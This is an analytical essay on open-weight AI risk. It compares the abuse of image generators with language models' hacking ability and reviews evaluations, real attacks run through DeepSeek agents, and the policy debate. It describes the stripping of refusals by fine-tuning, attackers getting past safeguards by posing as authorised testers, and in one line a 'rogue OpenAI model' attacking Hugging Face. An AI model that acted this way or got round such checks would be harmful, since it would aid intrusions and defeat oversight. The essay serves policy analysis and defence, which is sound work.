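Few other developers seem to have tested their models this way. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Their survey appeared in August 2026 but concentrates on models from 2025, so some developers may have done it since. Others may have done it without publishing the results.

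### Problems without a good solution

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. One is that safeguards often look stronger in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Researchers have reported defences that survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when others attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. GIFT's 2,500 steps for images and the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* both come from the teams that built the defences, so independent attackers might break them sooner.

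Another approach is to teach a model false information about dangerous subjects so that it gives useless answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with rewritten biology documents and found no convincing benefit over filtering. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing.

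A developer could release a model gradually by keeping part of the model on its own servers during a trial period and letting users run the rest. But users might be able to reconstruct the missing part, and sending data between the two parts slows the model down.

Hosting sites also need a way to identify altered models whose uploaders disguise them. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone which base model another model came from. This method could help a site trace republished copies, but it wouldn't show whether somebody had removed a model's refusals. The site would have to test each model for that, and Casper and colleagues say there is still no practical system for testing thousands of them, especially if the tests include fine-tuning.

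## Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Anyone can download an altered language model from Hugging Face, but very few people can run the largest ones at home. This obstacle never existed for image generators. It is one of several differences that limit what we can predict about open language models from the record of image, video and voice generators. Some of these differences make open language models look safer than image generators, and others make them look more dangerous.

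### Twenty-two graphics cards

To run a model, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. The number of bytes is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An image generator with 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 24 gigabytes, all the memory on one high-end consumer graphics card. Mistral Large 4, a language model with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs about 525 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which is the memory of about 22 such cards. The table adds three open-weight language models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Their sizes come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, SecureWorld's *Alert* and the investor Tunguz.

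| Language model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 24-gigabyte cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 16 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 59 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Comparing the number of cards understates the difference, because at 4 bits per parameter the image generator would need only 6 gigabytes, and Mistral Large 4 takes about 88 times as much.

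This keeps out hobbyists with gaming computers, who could train a LoRA of a neighbour in an evening. Careful offenders also lose some of the privacy that attracts them to open weights, because they have to use another company's computers.

But renting a computer to run an open-weight language model is cheap. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such an attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, and about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models. A person who rents a computer and installs the model also has more privacy than one who sends requests to a hosted copy.

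Cost may still matter to people who run attacks all day. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3 and thinks the model is too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

Small models are improving too. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from July 2023 scored 15% on a test of school maths problems, while an 8-billion-parameter model from May 2026 scored 93%. The newer model would fit on a cheap graphics card. This suggests that a task that needs 22 cards today may need far fewer in a few years. It doesn't show that small models are dangerous now, because solving school maths problems is very different from breaking into a network.

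### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Each sexual deepfake injures a particular person, and the total harm is large because there are so many of them. A biological attack aided by a language model might never happen, but a single one could kill thousands of people. Incident counts are therefore a reasonable guide to the harm from deepfakes but a very poor guide to the risk of a biological attack.

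Suppose we could measure both in the same units, which is already a contentious step. A frequent kind of abuse happens 10,000 times a year and does one unit of harm each time, or 10,000 units a year. A disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would do 2 million units of harm, so its expected harm is:

0.01 × 2,000,000 = 20,000 units a year

By this measure the disaster is the bigger problem. But there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without one, and anyone counting incidents would then find 50,000 of the other kind and no disasters.

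Suppose a new model raises the frequent abuse by 10% and doubles the yearly chance of disaster to 2%. The first change adds 1,000 units a year, and officials with good records would notice it fairly soon. The second adds 20,000 units a year on average, but five years without a disaster are still 90% likely, so waiting that long would hardly help anyone tell whether the chance had doubled. If the chance is the same every year, five years without a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

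Waiting for evidence can therefore make sense for frequent abuse. A delay of a few months leads to a few hundred units of harm, and people can use what they learn to guide the next release, though they can't recall the weights already released. For the disaster, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself, which causes 2 million units of harm.

The 1% is invented, so this example doesn't show that the danger is large. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the expected harm would be two units a year, and the five years without a disaster would look the same. The estimate has to come from evidence other than a count of disasters, such as the laboratory trial with novices or OpenAI's attack on its own model. The frequent harm could also be the greater one, since with different numbers a million injured children would outweigh an unlikely attack.

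Hacking falls between the two. Most attacks are separate, countable events, but a single one could shut down a hospital system or a power grid.

### Who has to be deterred

Inconvenience works well against a large number of people who don't care very much. If closing a website stops nine out of ten of the 10,000 people who would have made fake nudes, 9,000 give up. Suppose the same measure had a 90% chance of stopping each of 20 groups planning a serious attack, and that the outcomes were independent. There would still be an 88% chance that at least one group carried on, and a single group might be enough to cause serious harm.

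Inconvenience also wouldn't stop nine in ten state-backed hacking groups, because they have money, time and people who can install a model. It does seem to affect which model they use. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told reporters that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful "with very low cyber guardrails", whereas Western models take much more effort to get round.

The division between many clumsy abusers and a few capable attackers isn't fixed, though. Much of the worry about open language models is that they will let unskilled people do what only experts could before. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had used language models to run attacks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report, says two of the groups showed less technical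 skill but still broke into several targets. If such groups become common, making language models harder to get would matter more than it does now.

### What defenders can do

Software makers can repair flaws, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon however good the model's advice was. The victims of image generators have no similar defence. This difference favours open language models, since other people can still prevent the harm after the weights are released.

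These defences depend on people using them in time. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks that CrowdStrike (2026) saw on flaws with published attack code came within 48 hours of release. The company sells protection against such attacks and counted only those it saw, but many organisations would struggle to test and install a fix in two days even if the true share were much lower. DNA screening has a similar weakness, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

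Defenders can also use the same models. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest for finding flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Experts he consulted expect more attacks soon and better defences later. Organisations that are slow to install fixes would suffer most in the meantime.

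### When the model does the work

In hacking, a language model can now work as an agent, which means that other software lets it run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. The harm can then come from what the model does. The causal chain for a weapon doesn't cover this case, because it was based on the assumption that the model gives advice and a person does everything else.

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete the attack alone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI's joint study with the American government testing centre CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

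The same study used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The table combines these results with two tests of GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The closed models' average score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
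|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | Kimi K3: 17. GLM-5.2: 11 | Most capable US models: 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Two best models: 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Kimi K3: 32%. GLM-5.2: 24% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
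| Attack scenarios by the security firm Irregular | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
| Anthropic's test of working attacks on software flaws | GLM-5.3: 12% of attempts | Claude Mythos: 14% |

The closed models are clearly better on most of these measures. The exception is the last row, which comes from Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, but it had no obvious reason to understate Mythos's results.

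One success in ten is a loose estimate, and Kimi K3's true success rate on that network could be anything from well under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, an attacker who tried 20 equally weak networks would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. Real networks may be harder, though an attacker with no particular target can look for weak ones. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for triggering an alarm, and a route its designers built in.

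An agent also gets quick feedback, as someone making a fake picture does. It can usually check within seconds whether a password worked and try something else if it didn't, so the person running it needs less skill.

Closed models have gone further. In December 2026, AISI published a test on a network with stronger protection and no planned route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

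AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Earlier, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different targets and AISI's unmonitored network wasn't fully hardened.

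OpenAI can still limit who uses GPT-6 Astra and refuse dangerous requests, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could do neither.

### Four months' warning

Defenders can use the time before open models catch up with closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. They found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The group's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

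For hacking alone, the gap between open and closed models seems to be longer but shrinking. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model from February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it had fewer of these simulations.

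The size of the lag also depends on the model and the tests. The American centre CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI found it about five months behind on the short hacking tasks. Four months is a fair middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a few months for any particular danger.

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time". A software company could use a closed model to search its own products for flaws and publish fixes before attackers have an open model that can find them. Four months may be long enough for that, but it's probably too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. It's certainly too short for most legislatures, since even South Korea's law came more than two years after Stable Diffusion.

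In practice, defenders also get less warning than the four-month average, because they first have to get access to the closed model. SecureWorld notes that Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners, so a small company outside that programme could lose most of the four months. Some abilities may also arrive sooner than the average suggests. SecureWorld reports that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws only about two months after Mythos had alarmed governments. The ExploitBench results suggest that using a flaw is harder than finding one, but attacks often start with finding one.

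Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave Z.ai's testing partners a short head start, but the tests reported by The Straits Times suggest that the safeguards remained weak. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic got round its protections with fairly simple techniques.

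If open models stay four to seven months behind, one might match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Open image models also trail closed ones by several months, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, but potential victims can't use that time to protect themselves. With language models, the delay is useful as long as somebody uses it to fix software.

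### Misuse that has already happened

Anthropic had already documented AI-assisted hacking, but the accounts it banned were using a closed model. Attackers have now used open-weight models as well.

The best-documented case involves a Chinese-speaking attacker who called himself knaithe. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that he had connected DeepSeek to an agent program and sent the agent instructions through Telegram. The agent looked for vulnerable machines, downloaded attack code that other people had published, and tried it without his input.

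Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes one session in which an AI agent found 84 servers running a particular program and judged that only one might be vulnerable. That server had the wrong settings for the attack to work. The agent then chose another program, which was running on more than 647,000 servers, and worked out which older version it could attack. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked.

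Unit 42 estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. So the model saved its user a lot of work, though his only known successes came from work he did himself.

Other cases involve real damage but are weaker evidence about open weights. TeamT5 reports that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, and that one of them used DeepSeek to write attack code. But the researchers couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and the attacks might have increased anyway. The four groups CrowdStrike described attacked government targets in Brazil and Colombia, and one of them broke into at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. These groups mostly used Anthropic's Claude, along with some versions of DeepSeek, and often got the models to help by claiming to be doing authorised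 security testing.

Reports of "open-source AI" in an attack can also mislead. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a criminal who used OpenCode, an open-source agent program, to keep track of his intrusions. OpenCode can work with closed models as well as open ones, so its presence doesn't show which kind he used. His real successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes another ransomware attack that combined a human operator with an AI agent.

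Researchers learned about several of these attackers because the attackers were careless. Knaithe's own agent misconfigured a file server and exposed everything on it. CrowdStrike's four groups and the criminal with OpenCode had all left their systems open on the web. More careful groups may be using open models without anyone knowing, so these cases are better evidence that misuse happens than of how often it happens or how well it works.

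These cases also leave the marginal risk of open weights uncertain. Logs that name DeepSeek don't prove that an attacker ran the weights privately, because the company also offers its models as an online service. If knaithe used that service, the operator could have refused his requests, as Grok's operator could have. Claude's role in the CrowdStrike cases shows that attackers could also get help from a closed model with stronger safeguards. No one has publicly documented an attack in which an open-weight model helped somebody make a biological weapon, so the evidence on biology still consists of forecasts and tests.

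## How supporters and critics of open release use the record

Since 2023, people arguing about open-weight language models have cited the abuse of image generators. In their main texts, both sides accept that the abuse happened and that open models contributed to it. They disagree about who should have prevented it and what it implies for stronger models.

### The supporters' argument

The most careful version comes from researchers linked to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, advised governments on regulating open models. Stanford HAI (2024) followed with a letter to the US government from 21 signatories, writing in a personal capacity. Together they make roughly this argument:

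1. Open models bring large benefits, because they spread power over AI and let outsiders adapt and study it.
2. The added harm that researchers have documented is specific. It consists mainly of NCII and CSAM made with image generators.
3. Those generators are small, so a licence required only for models that take enormous computing power to train would miss them.
4. Governments can act further down the supply chain, for example against model-sharing sites and social networks.
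5. If developers were liable for everything users did with modified copies, many would stop releasing open models.
6. Governments should therefore target abusive uses, derivative models and distribution, and leave general models available unless stronger evidence of other harms appears.

Others share parts of this view. The American digital-rights group CDT (2024) named Stable Diffusion among the open models likely to bring benefits and warned that the First Amendment limits what the government can restrict. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng as saying that licences for large models would "impede open source development".

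The evidence strongly supports the point about size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 860 million parameters, while President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on models with tens of billions. The point is weaker for video, since Tencent's first HunyuanVideo had more than 13 billion. It is also an argument only against rules based on size or computing power. Arkansas and the European Union have since written rules that depend on what a system produces and how well its provider safeguards it, and those rules can apply to small models.

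It is still unclear whether action further down the supply chain works better. Bommasani and colleagues called this an open question, and the 2024 letter said only that the best places to intervene "may lie downstream". Civitai's ban on models of real people is the largest test so far, and nobody has measured whether it reduced the number of victims. Bommasani and colleagues also conceded that safeguards on closed models work relatively better against sexual imagery, and that monitoring can deter people from making it. They wrote this two years before Grok, but it means their case for openness never depended on open and closed image models being equally risky.

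Most of their evidence of benefits isn't about image, video or voice generators. They cite a European Commission finding that about €1 billion invested in open-source software added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy, but that finding is about ordinary software. They also report that developers of open models scored 20 percentage points higher on a transparency index. However, Kamachee and colleagues found the developers of open video models much less forthcoming about sexual misuse.

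A bolder version of the argument would add that society has already absorbed open image generators, but the Stanford researchers don't claim this. The closest claim is a more general one by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published by Meta, he writes that people have feared each transformative technology and that humanity has come out of each one with more prosperity, health and freedom. Even if that is true of image generators on average, it doesn't help a girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her. Nobody has measured the benefits and harms in a way that would show which is greater.

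### Meta's case for a balance of power

Zuckerberg's main argument is that AI is safest when many people have it, because they can check one another. In his example, one person with a superhumanly good hacking model could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems. He concludes that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake.

A recent case gives this some support. Hugging Face said in July 2026 that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but defenders do face the practical problem it described.

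Image generators are a counterexample to the general principle that distributing AI widely helps people defend themselves against its misuse. Having the same image generator doesn't protect a girl from a classmate who uses it to make sexual images of her. Zuckerberg discusses hacking, biological weapons and government surveillance at length, but not sexual imagery, where wide distribution helped abusers and gave victims almost no means of defending themselves.

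He also writes that if harmful examples of biological or chemical misuse begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Stability AI adjusted after the early misuse of Stable Diffusion, but most users stayed with the old version. A developer can't apply what it learns from early cases to weights it has already released, so it can plan to learn this way only if it expects those cases to be tolerable.

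### The critics' argument

No single critic makes the whole opposing argument either, but it goes like this:

1. Developers of open image and video generators could foresee that people would use them for sexual abuse.
2. The safeguards they attached failed almost at once.
3. Nobody could recall the weights.
4. Victims bore most of the cost.
5. Stronger open models will also have safeguards that users can remove and weights that nobody can recall, and they could do more damage.
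6. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of the most capable models, at least until they have good evidence that doing so is safe.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release realistic video generators without effective filtering or other safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". In comments quoted in NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a 2024 US government report, the child-protection nonprofit Thorn called the misuse of open models to generate child sexual abuse material "a harm occurring today". It said offenders were sexualising ordinary photographs of children to extort more children, and that children were using such images to bully one another.

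Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to stronger models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that open source has brought substantial net benefits for most software, but argue that some models expected in the near future may carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Developers should not open-source those models, they write, "at least not initially". They were therefore asking to delay open release, possibly permanently, only for a few models.

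The history of image generators supports the first three premises well. When Stable Diffusion came out, sexual deepfakes were nearly five years old and OpenAI had already described its own precautions. That is enough to call the abuse foreseeable, whether or not anyone warned Stability AI directly. Users could easily remove the safety filter, and they still have the weights. Developers of video models had even less excuse, because they could see what had happened with images.

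The evidence supports only half of the premise about stronger models. Users do remove refusals from language models, and developers can't recall the copies. But the harm from deepfakes doesn't show whether stronger models will do greater damage. The laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, and it isn't clear how much open weights have added to hacking. Some safeguards may also last longer in text models than they did in image generators.

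A critic can reply that an uncertain danger can justify caution if the mistake would be permanent. That is fair, but the estimate of the danger then has to come from experiments with language models. The history of image generators shows what happens when an estimate is too low.

Some critics want much more than Seger and colleagues asked for. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for governments to pause all advanced AI development (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That would stop closed models too, so it isn't really an argument about open weights.

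### The same facts, used twice

Much of the evidence appears in both arguments.

| Fact | What supporters conclude | What critics conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion was small | Licences for the largest models would have missed it | Anyone could run it at home, so precautions had to come before release |
| A developer can't control downloaded copies | Holding it liable for what users do would be unfair | It should do more before it gives up control |
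| Closed services have produced sexual deepfakes too | Rules should target the images, whatever made them | An operator can still restrict its service afterwards, as X eventually did |
| There is little evidence of serious harm from large open models | Restrictions would be premature | Evidence may arrive when it is too late to act |

Distinguishing a developer's choices before release from users' actions afterward makes the disagreement about control easier to settle. Alibaba can't stop a stranger from making a sexual video with Wan today, but it could choose what went into the training data. A law could require developers to take reasonable precautions before release without making them liable for every picture a stranger makes. The Stanford researchers' objection is strong against such liability but much weaker against this duty of care. The duty would still be expensive for a small developer,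 especially if the law didn't say which precautions were enough.

The last row of the table is harder to judge because both conclusions follow from the same gap in the evidence. A government that waits may let through a model it would have wanted to stop, while acting early may block useful research because of a danger that never appears. The American government faced this choice in 2024.

### What the NTIA decided

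Biden's order asked for a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024.

NTIA largely agreed with the critics on sexual imagery. It found that open models increased the risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both closed models and older technology. It noted that a closed model had made the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but said that open models generate most such content. That claim is plausible, but the official counts can't confirm it. NTIA thought current open models might add little to the risk of political deepfakes, since people could already make them with closed models.

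NTIA's recommendation was closer to what supporters wanted. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

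These two findings are consistent because they concern different models. The order concerned very large models, and the NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as out of scope. No open image generator had that many parameters at the time. The agency therefore found the clearest harm in models it hadn't been asked to make rules for. It did suggest better moderation by online platforms and more support for victims. It also warned against relying on size, noting that one of Meta's 8-billion-parameter language models beat an older one with 70 billion on several tests.

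Under the monitoring plan in NTIA's *Recommendations*, the government would choose warning signs for each danger, decide in advance what level would justify action, and watch closed models for abilities that open ones would soon have. The agency called the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones the "policymaking runway", and said restrictions work best before any open model has the ability. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and that evidence might arrive only after release.

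Stable Diffusion suggests how relying on closed models for early warning about open ones could fail. DALL-E 2 came out four months earlier, but anyone watching for abuse of it in those months would have seen little, because OpenAI was blocking that abuse. A closed model gives a useful warning only if somebody tests what it can do without its safeguards. The NTIA did recommend testing closed models' abilities, so its plan might have caught the danger if the testers had removed the safeguards first.

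### American policy since 2024

The federal government still hasn't adopted a general restriction on publishing weights, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Supporters of open release had asked for rules like the Take It Down Act, which targets published images rather than models.

The NTIA advised against restrictions on the understanding that someone would monitor open models, but that monitoring now looks less secure. In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. If the sources are right, the government may learn what an American open model can do only after its release. Some monitoring continues, since CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models.

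Officials are also considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, according to a New York Post report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *Can Meta's New AI Model Muse Glimmer Beat Chinese Rivals?* (2026). Such limits would depend on who made a model, which has little to do with either side's argument. People have used both Alibaba's Wan, which is Chinese, and Stable Diffusion, which isn't, to make sexual imagery.

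### Between the poles

Many of the researchers hold positions between the two sides. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who were lead authors on the two 2023 papers, both later worked on the list of 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. Stella Biderman signed the Stanford letter and also co-wrote the video study by Kamachee and colleagues.

In that study, Kamachee and colleagues reject a ban because powerful open-weight models, they write, have real benefits and are probably inevitable. They recommend that developers filter the training data, test what users could modify a model to do, and release it in stages. The evidence for filtering is encouraging for specialised biology and mixed for sexual imagery. They also note that developers who describe their safeguards in detail invite criticism that they could avoid by staying silent. A legal duty to publish this information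 would remove the advantage of silence and help researchers learn which safeguards work.

Staged release would satisfy part of Seger and colleagues' request. Bommasani and colleagues describe steps between secrecy and publication, such as a website, a programming interface, and fine-tuning on the developer's own servers. A trial period is useful only if the developer is prepared to change or cancel the release because of what it finds. The developer also has to keep the weights secure during the trial, which didn't happen with Stable Diffusion.

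Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems without delaying the public release. He thinks even a month's delay could threaten America's lead, so the government would have little time for the repairs. Meta's independent directors will also approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. Zuckerberg doesn't say what the criteria are, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have stopped the release of a model like Stable Diffusion.

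Meta's position on open release has changed with its business as well as with the evidence. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the company's retreat from open models to the poor reception of Llama 4. By August 2026, Meta was releasing weights again and promising larger models.

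Preparation is more promising for software than for sexual deepfakes, but schools and police forces could still prepare for a new video generator, and removal services could hire more staff. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2023 that NCMEC might need more resources to deal with AI CSAM. Extra staff wouldn't prevent the first picture from being made, but they could help get it taken down sooner.
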